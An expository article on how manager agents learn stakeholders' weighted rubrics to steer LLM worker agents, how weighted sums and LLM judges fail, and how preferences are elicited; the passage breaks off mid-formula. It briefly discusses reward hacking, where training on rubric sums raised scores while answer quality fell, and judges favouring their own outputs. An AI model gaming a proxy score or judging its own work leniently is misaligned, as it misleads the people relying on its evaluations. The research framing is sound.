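# Learning stakeholders' preference rubrics to steer LLM worker agents, and the problem of serving several principals

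## Stakeholders, manager agents, worker agents and rubrics

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that plans, uses tools such as web search or a spreadsheet, and works through many steps with little supervision. AI companies now offer systems in which several agents share one job. A person states a goal, and a *manager agent* finds out what that person wants, works out what the goal requires, and divides the work among *worker agents*, directing them as they produce the output. The person is the *stakeholder*, a term that covers any person or group with preferences about how a task is done.

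A request usually leaves out most of what the stakeholder wants. Someone who asks for a draft contract with a new supplier probably has views on liability, price and delivery dates, and may put none of them in the request. The manager can fill the gap by writing a *rubric*, a set of criteria in plain language, each with a weight, for scoring an output. A criterion might be "limits our liability for late delivery". A *verifier*, either code or a language model, scores the draft on each criterion, usually from 0 to 1. The weighted total is the *proxy score*. It takes the place of the *true utility*, the stakeholder's actual ranking of outputs expressed as numbers, which no agent can observe directly.

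Some of these systems are large. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a research feature in which one agent plans an investigation from the user's question and creates other agents to search in parallel. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 is larger. Its manager creates up to 100 workers and coordinates up to 1,500 steps, and the later K2.6 raises those limits to 300 workers and 4,000 steps, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). Nobody can follow that many steps as they happen, so the stakeholder has to rely on the manager having understood the job.

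In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of the manager's role. Their manager breaks a goal into a graph of dependent tasks, assigns them to workers (who may be people as well as programs), monitors progress, revises the plan when circumstances change, and keeps the stakeholder informed. They describe this as a move from a human "in the loop", who has to approve most critical decisions, to a human "on the loop", who sets objectives and oversees the work while the manager handles the detail.

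### Steering workers from outside

A language model's output depends on its parameters (the numbers fixed during training) and the text it receives. Many worker models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the parameters private and customers exchange text with the model through an application programming interface (API). *ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026), the framework that most directly combines manager agents with learned rubrics, starts from this restriction, assuming that a manager cannot change its workers' parameters and has to influence them through communication.

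Some developers have offered a partial way around the restriction by selling fine-tuning, in which a customer submits examples or a scoring program and the developer trains a private copy of the model. But in May 2026 OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from January 6, 2027 its active existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs either. Copies they have already trained will run only until OpenAI retires the base model. This is one company's policy, and anyone who runs a model with downloadable parameters can still retrain it. A rubric has a practical advantage because its owner can give the same text to a replacement model, though that model may follow it somewhat differently.

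Managers do have some choice over who does the work. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a study of language models in the managing role, the manager specifies a role, an underlying model, a set of tools and a prompt for each worker it creates. Once a closed model has the job, two means of control remain:

- **Instruction.** The manager puts the rubric into the worker's prompt before the work begins, so that the worker knows what the stakeholder cares about and how much.
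- **Selection.** The manager asks for several outputs, scores each against the rubric and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This is *best-of-N selection*, where N is the number of outputs.

Instructing workers with a rubric depends on their ability to act on what they read. Selecting among their drafts is limited to what they have produced, so if every draft omits a liability clause, the selected one will too. When the same rubric is used for both, a mistaken weight first pushes the workers towards the wrong kind of draft and then favours the draft that went furthest in that direction.

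However, whoever builds the system may well control the manager's parameters. *E³-Orch* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains only the manager and treats the frozen workers as part of the environment in which it acts.

This kind of training relies on a *reward signal*, a number that rates something a model has done, with higher numbers for better results. The number can come from a software test, a person's rating or the total score on a rubric.

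*Reinforcement learning* uses the reward signal to change the model. The model attempts a task many times and receives a score for each attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide explains.

A *language-model judge* is a model that scores an output against a given criterion. It can assess qualities that are hard to check with code, such as whether a clause is clear, but it makes mistakes. In the ARCANE experiments, Masters and colleagues used judges from different model families than the workers, to reduce the risk of a judge favouring work like its own.

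The choice of reward signal matters a good deal when serving stakeholders. Liu and colleagues reward their manager for a correct final answer, as judged against a reference answer or by the benchmark's own evaluator. They add rewards for low cost and for plans that the system can execute. The trained manager beat the strongest competing methods by 0.7 to 3.8 points across seven benchmarks, including mathematics and research questions. A supplier contract, however, has no reference answer. Two competent lawyers could write quite different drafts, and which is better depends partly on the stakeholder's preferences.

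### A game with hidden preferences

Masters and colleagues put the stakeholder's preferences inside a formal model of the work, a *partially observable stochastic game*. "Stochastic" means that chance affects what happens next; "partially observable" means that each agent sees only some of the situation. The players are the manager and the workers. At every step the state of the game is a tuple

*s* = ⟨*G*, *W*, *C*, *X*, *U*⟩

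with the following parts:

- *G*, the graph of tasks and the dependencies between them;
- *W*, the available workers, with their capabilities, assignments and costs;
- *C*, the messages that the agents have exchanged;
- *X*, the documents, code and other products so far;
- *U*, the stakeholder's preference weights for how the workers complete the tasks, for instance the relative importance of cost, speed and quality.

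Each player observes its part of the state and chooses an action. The manager can inspect a task, add or split tasks, assign them or send a message, while a worker uses its tools or asks for more information. A function *P*(*s′*, *o* | *s*, *a*) gives the probability that the joint action *a* changes the state from *s* to *s′* and that the players receive the observations *o*. The manager's reward follows the stakeholder's preferences. It can include completion of the whole job as well as time, cost and quality, weighted according to *U*, and it includes penalties for breaking constraints such as a legal requirement. A worker's reward may cover only its own tasks, so the model can represent a worker that finishes its tasks on time at the expense of the project.

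This model differs from a scheduling problem in how it treats *U*. The manager sees the task graph and the messages, but it may not see *U*. It would then not fully know the formula for its reward, and would have to infer the weights from questions, corrections or earlier work. *U* can also change during the work, as when a stakeholder who wanted the cheapest contract learns that the current supplier is about to close. Masters and colleagues offer two ways to represent this. The stakeholder can be another player, whose actions include revising *U*, or a passive part of the environment, whose preferences shift according to the probabilities in *P*. Their simulator, MA-Gym, takes the first approach.

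Their paper's introduction refers to projects with multiple stakeholders, but the formal model has only one. That stakeholder has several objectives, which may conflict. For example, a more careful contract takes longer and costs more. A single set of weights determines how much delay the extra care is worth, and the manager has to discover those weights and track any changes in them.

With several people in charge, there is no such set of weights to discover. A second stakeholder could be added to the game as another player with their own reward, but the manager's reward refers to one *U*, and the model does not specify how to form it from two people's conflicting preferences. Masters and colleagues use *Pareto optimality* to pick out efficient outcomes among the players, but this does not resolve the conflict either. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no change could make one party better off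 without making another worse off, so two stakeholders with opposed wishes could each have a favourite policy that is Pareto-optimal.

### Stakeholders and principals

A *principal* is a stakeholder whom the agent acts for and whose instructions or interests it is meant to serve. Having preferences about a task does not entitle a stakeholder to direct it. For example, a supplier has preferences about the contract its customer is drafting, but the customer's agents do not work for the supplier.

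Askell and Carlsmith make a similar distinction in *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They use "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, as distinct from people whose interests deserve weight, such as third parties in a conversation. A model negotiating for one person, for example, should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. On this view, the supplier can expect the customer's manager agent to deal fairly, but not to include the supplier's preferences in its rubric.

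Under the same text, a Claude model that directs others acts as an operator (a business that builds on the model) or a user towards each of them. It treats what they send back as information and has no duty to follow any instructions it contains. So if a worker's draft includes the sentence "approve this version", the manager considers it but need not obey it. The manager acts as the worker's principal, but the preferences it passes on still belong to the people it serves.

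*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses "principal" more widely, to cover both those who build, deploy, use or profit from an AI system and those whom the system merely affects. LaCroix borrows the term from economics, where a principal delegates decisions to an agent who may have different aims or better information. The wider meaning helps a manager agent consider affected outsiders, but the agent also has to know whose instructions to act on, and the narrower meaning is more useful for that. LaCroix's central observation, that a system can be well aligned relative to one principal and badly aligned relative to another, holds under either meaning.

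Serving several principals introduces a second kind of weight, which is easy to confuse with the first. *Criterion weights* express how much one stakeholder cares about each criterion, and they sum to 1. *Principal weights* express how much the agent counts each principal's preferences when it combines them. If a company's lawyer gives compliance a criterion weight of 0.7, the manager can try to learn that by asking. But asking the lawyer won't settle the principal weights, such as whether the lawyer's view should count for twice as much as the finance department's, so somebody with authority over both has to decide.

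### Three drafts of a supplier contract

In an invented example, a company needs a contract with a supplier, and its manager agent has obtained three drafts from the workers. Verifiers have scored each draft on compliance with law and company policy, on low cost, and on how soon deliveries can start (speed). Higher scores are better on every criterion, so 0.8 on low cost indicates a cheap contract.

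| Draft | Compliance | Low cost | Speed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Draft A is careful, B is cheap but slow, and C starts deliveries immediately but offers little legal protection. The three stakeholders inside the company are its legal counsel, its finance department and the product team waiting for the parts. They weight the criteria as follows.

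| Stakeholder | Compliance | Low cost | Speed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Counsel | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Finance | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

To find a stakeholder's total for a draft, the manager multiplies each score by the matching weight and adds the results. For counsel and draft A:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.63 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.78

The same calculation gives all nine totals, with each stakeholder's highest in bold.

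| Draft | Counsel | Finance | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | **0.78** | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.60 | **0.70** | 0.36 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | **0.86** |

The example simplifies by assuming that all three stakeholders accept the same verifier scores and differ only in their weights. In a real company, counsel and the product team might also disagree about whether draft C complies with the law.

Suppose first that counsel is the only principal. The three criteria conflict, but draft A scores highest under counsel's weights. The manager may not know those weights. If it does not ask and weights the criteria equally, the totals are 0.63 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.67 for C, so it keeps draft C, which counsel ranks last.

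If all three are principals, the manager faces three different first choices. Asking more questions will not help, because the manager could know all nine criterion weights exactly and still not know which draft to keep. Keeping A would leave the product team with 0.54 instead of 0.86, and keeping C would leave counsel with 0.50 instead of 0.78. The manager needs an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns several principals' preferences into one choice, and different rules can favour different drafts.

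## How a rubric turns preferences into a score

In ARCANE, Masters and colleagues write the proxy score as a formula. For a task *x*, an output *y* and a rubric with *M* criteria, it is

*û*(*y* | *x*) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ · *v*ⱼ(*c*ⱼ, *x*, *y*), for *j* = 1, …, *M*

where *c*ⱼ is the text of criterion *j*, *w*ⱼ is its weight, and *v*ⱼ is the verifier's score for the output on that criterion. The total always lies between 0 and 1. The contract totals in the previous section come from this formula. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the same sum as the general form of a rubric reward.

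The proxy score *û* only has to rank outputs in the same order as the true utility, so that one draft scores higher than another exactly when the stakeholder prefers it. Masters and colleagues require this only for outputs that their workers might produce. A rubric that ranks one worker's drafts correctly may therefore fail on another worker's drafts.

### Code checks and language-model judges

A code check suits anything a program can decide, such as whether a file opens, a required field is present or a column adds up. It takes little compute and returns the same result every time. Tone, factual consistency and the quality of an argument need a language-model judge. The judge in ARCANE can read rendered spreadsheets, PDFs and charts, and it scores each one from 0 to 1 against a fixed prompt. Masters and colleagues prefer code wherever both would work.

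Whether a criterion can be checked often depends on its wording. A program can check "the report contains three to five recommendations", but no verifier can do much with "the output is good". Many qualities are hard to reword this way. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a language model try to match 75 criteria for summaries, medical conversations and chatbot replies to four simple code checks, and it matched none of them.

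### The gold rubrics

GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks whose outputs are files such as reports and spreadsheets. Expert annotators wrote "gold" rubrics for 219 of these tasks. The ARCANE experiments use these rubrics as a stand-in for the stakeholder's true utility and to train a manager to write its own rubrics. Judges score 1,931 of the gold rubrics' 2,601 criteria (74.2%), and code scores the other 670 (25.8%).

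Each rubric has three stages. The *gate* stage covers structure and completeness, *verification* covers correctness, and *quality* covers polish and usefulness. The rubric for a healthcare financial report shows how the stages work together.

| Stage | Criterion | Points | Verifier |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Gate | Valid Word document | 10 | Code |
| Gate | Required sections present | 10 | Code |
| Gate | Includes a chart or table | 5 | Code |
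| Verification | Revenue totals match the source | 20 | Code |
| Verification | Figures are internally consistent | 15 | Both |
| Verification | Identifies the top three revenue and expense categories | 15 | Judge |
| Quality | Professional tone | 10 | Judge |
| Quality | Actionable recommendations | 10 | Judge |
| Quality | Polished formatting | 5 | Judge |

Under the guidance, each rubric should have 9 to 12 criteria, with 20–30% of the weight on the gate, 40–50% on verification and 20–30% on quality. Annotators did not always follow it. In the gold rubric for a task about recreation workers, the gate has 5% of the weight and quality has 42%.

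Two annotators worked independently on 20 of the tasks. Their agreement on which criteria to include had a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They chose the same type of verifier in 91% of cases. Their weights differed by 3.2 points on average, which is noticeable when a criterion may be worth only 5 or 10 points. A senior annotator settled the disagreements.

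These figures suggest that trained experts can agree on what a good report contains, but they don't establish that a particular hospital director would choose the same weights. The gold rubrics are also weighted sums, so an experiment that treats them as the true utility cannot detect preferences that a weighted sum can't express.

### What a weighted sum gets wrong

**Strengths can offset failure on an essential criterion.** Suppose a contract rubric weights commercial terms at 0.6, style at 0.3 and a signature block at 0.1. Two drafts both score 0.8 on terms. The first has a signature block and scores 0.5 on style, for a total of 0.48 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.73. The second has no signature block but scores 0.9 on style, for a total of 0.48 + 0.27 = 0.75, so the manager keeps the second draft even though it lacks a signature block.

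Giving a criterion a larger weight only partly solves the problem. Failing the criterion lowers the score by at most its weight *w*, and the other criteria can contribute up to 1 − *w*. A draft that fails the criterion always scores lower than one that fully meets it only if *w* is above 0.5, and only one criterion in a rubric can have a weight that large.

The gate stage of the gold rubrics has the same weakness despite its name, because the formula adds gate points like any others. A healthcare report that omits required sections but is otherwise perfect would score 90. A complete and correct report that earns half the quality points would score 87.5.

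*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures this effect in medical advice. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculated the weighted sum. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. When they trained a small model to maximise such a sum, its rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model did the scoring, not clinicians, but two judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers.

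**Overlapping criteria count the same concern twice.** If a stakeholder cares equally about liability and price, but the rubric has two differently worded criteria for liability and one for price, each with a weight of 1/3, the rubric can rank drafts incorrectly. Suppose draft L scores 0.9 on liability and 0.5 on price, while draft P scores 0.5 and 1.0. P would score higher if the two concerns had equal weight (0.75 to 0.70), but L scores higher under the rubric (0.77 to 0.67). Under the gold-rubric guidance, annotators are asked to avoid such redundancy, and Shan and Shao list a method that adjusts weights for correlations between criteria.

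Even without overlap, criteria of equal weight can have unequal influence if a judge's scores vary more on one than on another. A judge might give 0.9 or 0.1 on one criterion, depending on whether the output satisfies it, but 0.6 or 0.4 on another. If each has a weight of 0.5, satisfying the first adds 0.4 to the total and satisfying the second adds only 0.1. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes this problem in judges that correctly separate good outputs from bad ones. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would remove the imbalance, but also any partial credit. The paper's method keeps some of the detail by flattening only the scores beyond the typical low and high values in the current group of outputs.

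**Some criteria matter only if others hold.** A penalty clause for late delivery is of little use in a contract without a delivery date, but if the clause has a weight of 0.2, including it still adds 0.2 to the weighted sum. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* that deductions have the same problem: an answer should lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer only if it gives medical advice.

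### Gates, groups and single ratings

The simplest repair for an essential requirement is a true gate, which multiplies the total instead of adding to it:

*û*(*y* | *x*) = *G* · Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *v*ⱼ

*G* is 1 if the output meets every mandatory criterion and 0 otherwise. If the signature block is mandatory, the second contract draft scores 0 and the first still scores 0.73.

*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do banking work, applies this rule to its mandatory requirements. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has a machining task in which the cutting program must pass a collision check before it earns any points for the shape of the part. In *CARE* (2026), the veto covers only criteria meant to stop reward hacking, which is raising the proxy score without raising the true utility. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has a stricter rule for partly met criteria, setting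 the reward to 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if the output only partly satisfies two essential criteria.

Gates make a verifier's mistakes more harmful. Suppose a judge wrongly fails a good output on 5% of mandatory criteria, and its errors are independent. With five such criteria, a good output has a 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 chance of passing them all, so nearly a quarter of good outputs would score 0. If every draft fails, the manager also has no basis for choosing between them. A gate therefore works best when code checks a requirement that the stakeholder would not trade away.

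For criteria that depend on others, Lv and colleagues propose a softer rule. They reduce the credit for a criterion according to how likely it is that its prerequisite holds:

credit = *w* · *v* · [*q* + (1 − *q*) · *λ*]

Here *q* is the probability that the prerequisite holds, and *λ* is the share of credit that remains if it does not. *λ* is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a criterion that is irrelevant without the other. If a delivery date is a strong prerequisite for the penalty clause, the clause earns 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 in a contract with no date. If the judge is half sure that there is a date, the clause earns 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12.

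Lv and colleagues trained models with each rule and tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 66.4 with the plain sum, 64.0 with hard gates on the dependencies and 72.6 with the soft rule. The rules ranked in the same order for a Llama model. The researchers attribute the lower scores of hard gates to noisy judges. This is a reason to be careful with gates that rely on judges, but it is little evidence against a gate on a signature block, which code can check.

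*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests two other repairs. One sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. A group also loses its credit if the answer commits the failure named for that group, such as delaying urgent care. Training with this rule gave an appropriateness score of 36.8, compared with 26.0 for the plain sum and 54.1 for the untrained model. Coverage was slightly higher than with the plain sum. Strong groups can still offset weak ones.

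The other repair is to have the judge read the whole rubric and return a single holistic rating. This recovered nearly 40% of the appropriateness that the plain sum had lost. A judge can recognise that good style doesn't make up for a missing signature block, even if nobody wrote a gate for it. But the stakeholder can no longer recompute the total or see how changing a weight affected it, so this method loses the transparency that is one of the main reasons for using a rubric.

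### Verdicts as evidence of quality

In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (September 2026), Yazdani, Souri and colleagues replace the sum with a method from educational testing. They treat a rubric like an exam, where the pattern of passes and failures is evidence about one underlying quality, *z*. Each criterion has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply it separates good outputs from poor ones. The chance of a pass is

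P(pass) = Φ(*a*(*z* − *b*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A small network predicts *a* and *b* from the text of the task and the criterion. The reward is the most probable value of *z* given all the verdicts and a starting assumption that most outputs are near average.

This example uses three criteria of equal weight, with difficulties −1, 0 and 1, a discrimination of 1, and a standard normal starting assumption for *z*. One draft fails only the hardest criterion, and another fails only the easiest. Both have a weighted sum of 0.67, but their estimated qualities are 0.34 and 0.25, respectively. Failing an easy criterion lowers the estimate more because a good draft is unlikely to fail it. When an output has a 90% chance of passing a criterion, a failure carries nine times as much evidence as a pass.

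Training Qwen3.5-4B on this reward raised the share of criteria satisfied by an average of 1.7 percentage points across four datasets, compared with training on the weighted sum. For the other two models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each result comes from one training run. The reduction in judge calls may be more useful. Yazdani and colleagues judged only the most informative half of the criteria and stayed within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with all criteria judged.

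The method is a poor fit for a stakeholder whose criteria involve trade-offs. It assumes that all criteria reflect one shared quality, but in the supplier contract the fastest draft is also the least compliant. The assigned weights do not enter the reward, so the company's counsel and its product team would get the same ranking of the three drafts from the same verdicts, even though they want different things.

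### How reliable the judges are

All of these rules depend on the verifier scores, and a heavy weight on a criterion magnifies any error in its score. Under counsel's weights, contract draft A beats draft B by 0.78 to 0.60. If the judge mistakenly scored B's compliance at 0.9 instead of 0.6, B's total would rise to 0.81 and the manager would keep the wrong draft.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared judges' ratings with human labels on 5,003 pairs of an output and a criterion. On yes-or-no criteria, three inexpensive language models matched the human label about 70–80% of the time. Results on graded scales varied much more. For essays by language learners, the judges chose the labelled level 14–30% of the time, though human raters agreed with one another only 51% of the time.

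The same researchers built open-source software for rubric scoring. It sends each criterion to the judge separately, shuffles the answer options and lets the judge decline to answer. When Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested it in *Autorubric*, a judge graded chemistry answers with 78.0% accuracy, or 80.7% after seeing five worked examples. On four multi-level criteria for chatbot replies, a judge picked the exact level 38–58% of the time and came within one level 85–93% of the time, so small differences in partial credit aren't very reliable. The choice of judge mattered more than any setting. With the default settings, three models from different developers matched 60%, 51% and 19% of the reference labels.

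Some studies report much better agreement between judges and humans. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which covers software specifications, a single judge agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria, and the two human reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6%. For financial reports, *FinResearchBench II* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.69 between judges and experts and 0.62 between experts.

Much of the variation seems to come from the kind of criterion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares the same five judges and three people on the same items with different rubrics. Agreement between judges and people was 88% of the agreement among people on a verifiable rubric, but 58% and 66% on two subjective ones. Difficulty also matters. GPT-4o, an older but widely used judge, was right only 56% of the time on the hard cases in *RubricEval* (2026). Judges in that test did better with one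 criterion at a time than with a whole checklist.

Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than one might expect. In their comparison of decision models, Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the most confident errors of Jev, a classifier built for such verdicts. The language models repeated 96% of those errors, compared with about 50% if their mistakes had been independent. More expensive models repeated them too.

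Agreement between judges is also a weak guide to whether a rubric captures what people want. Han and Kim had a language model rewrite the criteria on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and chatbot replies, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. A manager that revises a rubric until its judges agree may get more consistent scores that are no closer to the stakeholder's preferences.

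Judges can also favour their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found this even on criteria that code could check. When an output failed an instruction, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it. On a medical benchmark, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Using a panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

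Despite the stated precaution of using different model families, ARCANE's appendices list GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as judges and GPT-5 as the worker, all from OpenAI. A bias that raises the scores of all of one worker's drafts equally doesn't change their ranking, but it could still let a failing draft pass a gate or make one worker look better than another.

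## Finding out what a stakeholder wants

A reliable judge is of little use if the rubric contains the wrong criteria. The manager can learn the right criteria from the stakeholder's past work, answers to questions, and corrections to drafts. Researchers call this process *elicitation*.

### Interviews run by a language model

People who want a model to follow their preferences have usually had to label many examples or write out instructions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) proposed having the model interview the person instead, which they called *generative active task elicitation* (GATE).

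In the GATE experiments, 388 participants each used either GATE or one of several older methods on one of three tasks: choosing articles to read, deciding when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or deciding which email addresses a program should accept. With GATE, GPT-4 read a short description of the task and the conversation so far, then wrote the next question. One version invented concrete cases for the person to judge, such as an article they might want to read. Another asked yes-or-no questions, and a third asked open-ended ones. After five minutes, GPT-4 used the transcript to predict the person's judgments on new cases.

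The interviews gave better predictions than participants' own written instructions in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than written instructions in all three tasks, although the moral-reasoning experiment was too small to establish a difference. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing instructions, and often less demanding.

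In the email task, written instructions made the predictions slightly worse than having no information about the person. This may be noise, but some participants had stated rules they did not follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" but later accepted a ".edu" address. When a stakeholder states a firm rule, such as "the price must be fixed", a manager could therefore describe a contract that breaks the rule and ask whether it would be acceptable.

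Later systems choose what to ask about more systematically. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a model lists the attributes on which the available options differ and asks only about those that earlier answers haven't settled. If the user has already said they like cold drinks, it might still ask about sweetness and healthiness, but not temperature.

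*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a simple interviewer as a baseline. It asks one question per turn, offers a few fixed levels as answers, then writes a profile that rates each preference from 1 to 5 and cites evidence from the conversation. The profile looks much like a rubric, but its ratings measure how much of something the person wants, rather than the weight of each criterion. Someone with a 5 for detail wants a lot of detail but might still care more about accuracy. A manager would have to ask separately how much each preference matters.

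### The consultation in ARCANE

In ARCANE, the manager consults the stakeholder before any worker begins. It reads the task and any preferences the stakeholder has already stated, asks a few clarifying questions, and turns the answers into a rubric. The answers can include priorities, constraints or examples of a good result. In the experiments, a language model plays the stakeholder, and the manager trains on the resulting dialogues.

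Every question takes up some of the stakeholder's time. Masters and colleagues therefore subtract a cost from the manager's reward. The simulated stakeholder classifies each question as easy, medium or hard, and the cost is

*C* = log(1 + 0.1 *n*(easy) + 0.5 *n*(medium) + *n*(hard)) / log 16

where each *n* is the number of questions of that difficulty. For two easy questions, one medium and one hard, this gives log 2.7 / log 16 ≈ 0.36. A single hard question costs 0.25, the same as ten easy ones, and fifteen hard questions cost 1.

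Because of the logarithm, each further question of the same difficulty adds a smaller penalty than the one before, and the second hard question adds only 0.15. This makes sense if most of the burden comes from interrupting the stakeholder at all, but a busy lawyer might well find the tenth hard question more annoying than the first.

It is also unclear how strongly the penalty for asking questions influenced the manager. Masters and colleagues list a multiplier of 0.05, with which the four questions above would lower the reward by about 0.02. They also report that a single question reduced the reward by roughly 18%, which does not follow from the formula.

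The results also do not show how much the questions helped. Masters and colleagues compared each rubric's ranking of eight drafts with the gold rubric's ranking, using a measure that equals 1 when the two match. An untrained model that wrote its rubric without a consultation scored 0.80. Managers that consulted the stakeholder scored 0.81 or 0.87, depending on their training. These managers had both more training and more information than the untrained model, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

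### Choosing the question that matters most

A good question is one whose answer could change what the manager does. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this idea into a rule for deciding what to ask and when to stop. The agent starts with a set of possible preferences *θ* and a belief *b*(*θ*), the probability that each is the true one. If it acts now, it picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

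*V*(*b*) = maxₐ Σ *b*(*θ*) *U*(*θ*, *a*)

For a question *q*, the agent considers each possible answer *y*, works out how that answer would change its belief to *b*ᵧ, and finds the best action under the new belief. The value of the question is the average improvement:

VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *q*) *V*(*b*ᵧ) − *V*(*b*)

The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost *c* of asking. Otherwise it stops asking and acts.

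The three drafts of the supplier contract can illustrate the rule. Suppose that they belong to a small company with a single owner, and that the manager does not know her criterion weights. It thinks there is a 40% chance that she weights the criteria as counsel did, with compliance first, a 40% chance that she weights them as finance did, with low cost first, and a 20% chance that she weights them as the product team did, with speed first. Without asking, the manager would keep draft A, whose expected total is

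0.4 × 0.78 + 0.4 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.652

It can ask whether speed is her top priority or whether low cost is.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Draft kept after "yes" | Draft kept after "no" | Expected total | Value |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| Is speed your top priority? | 0.2 | C | A | 0.716 | 0.064 |
| Is low cost your top priority? | 0.4 | B | A | 0.700 | 0.048 |

The question about speed is worth more than the question about cost, even though the answer about cost is harder to predict and so carries more information (0.97 bits, compared with 0.72). If the owner cares most about speed, switching from A to C raises her total by 0.32, while an owner who cares most about cost gains only 0.12 from switching to B.

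Suppose that each question carries a penalty of 0.05. The manager should ask about speed first, and if the owner says yes, it should keep C and stop. If she says no, compliance and cost become equally likely priorities. Asking about cost would then raise the expected total from 0.68 to 0.74, so this question is now worth the penalty, although it was not at the start.

According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), the information in an answer has value only if it changes the agent's beliefs, its authorisation, or the value of its possible actions. Authorisation matters because a manager may be sure which draft is best and still need to ask for permission to send it to the supplier.

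Real managers do not start with three possibilities and their probabilities, so Dong and colleagues have a language model supply both the probabilities and the likely answers. They limit the questions to yes-or-no or multiple choice to keep the calculations manageable. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a model reads a weighted list of possible interpretations of the request and then writes its questions.

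Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games about animals and medical diagnoses, on flight recommendations, and on online shopping with vague requests. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, and the agent kept asking questions about a diagnosis for several rounds after a method based on confidence alone had stopped.

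The rule did less well when the penalty for each question was higher. In the guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 at a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10, it scored 1.38 and the best alternative scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, which was worse than the score of 0 for asking nothing. This may be because the model misjudged its own uncertainty, since its probabilities were less accurate for diagnoses than for animals. The researchers also supplied the candidate questions, so the experiments do not test whether a model can think of good ones.

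### Criteria from past work

Some preferences are easier to show than to state, and a stakeholder's old reports or emails may contain evidence that no interview would bring out. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, train a model to write a rubric from one person's past texts. Their method, PARL, has three steps:

1. **Propose criteria.** The model reads up to ten of the person's most recent texts and proposes ten criteria. Each should describe one feature, allow a yes-or-no verdict, and apply to future texts on other subjects.
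2. **Keep those that the history satisfies.** A judge checks each criterion against the texts that the model has just read. PARL discards any criterion that too few of them meet. The threshold can be as strict as 100%.
3. **Train the proposer.** The model earns a reward when its rubric scores another text by the same person above good imitations of that person's writing.

For one Amazon reviewer, the surviving criteria included using casual language with many contractions, joining sentences loosely, and tending to judge films on entertainment, pacing and suitability for families rather than on plot or direction.

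The imitations used in training come from five methods. The simplest is a model that knows nothing about the person, and the strongest are models trained on many users' writing. The judge estimates the probability that a text meets each criterion, and the average over the criteria is the text's score *S*. The main part of the reward multiplies one term for each imitation:

Γ = Π *σ*(20 · (*S*(own text) − *S*(imitation)))

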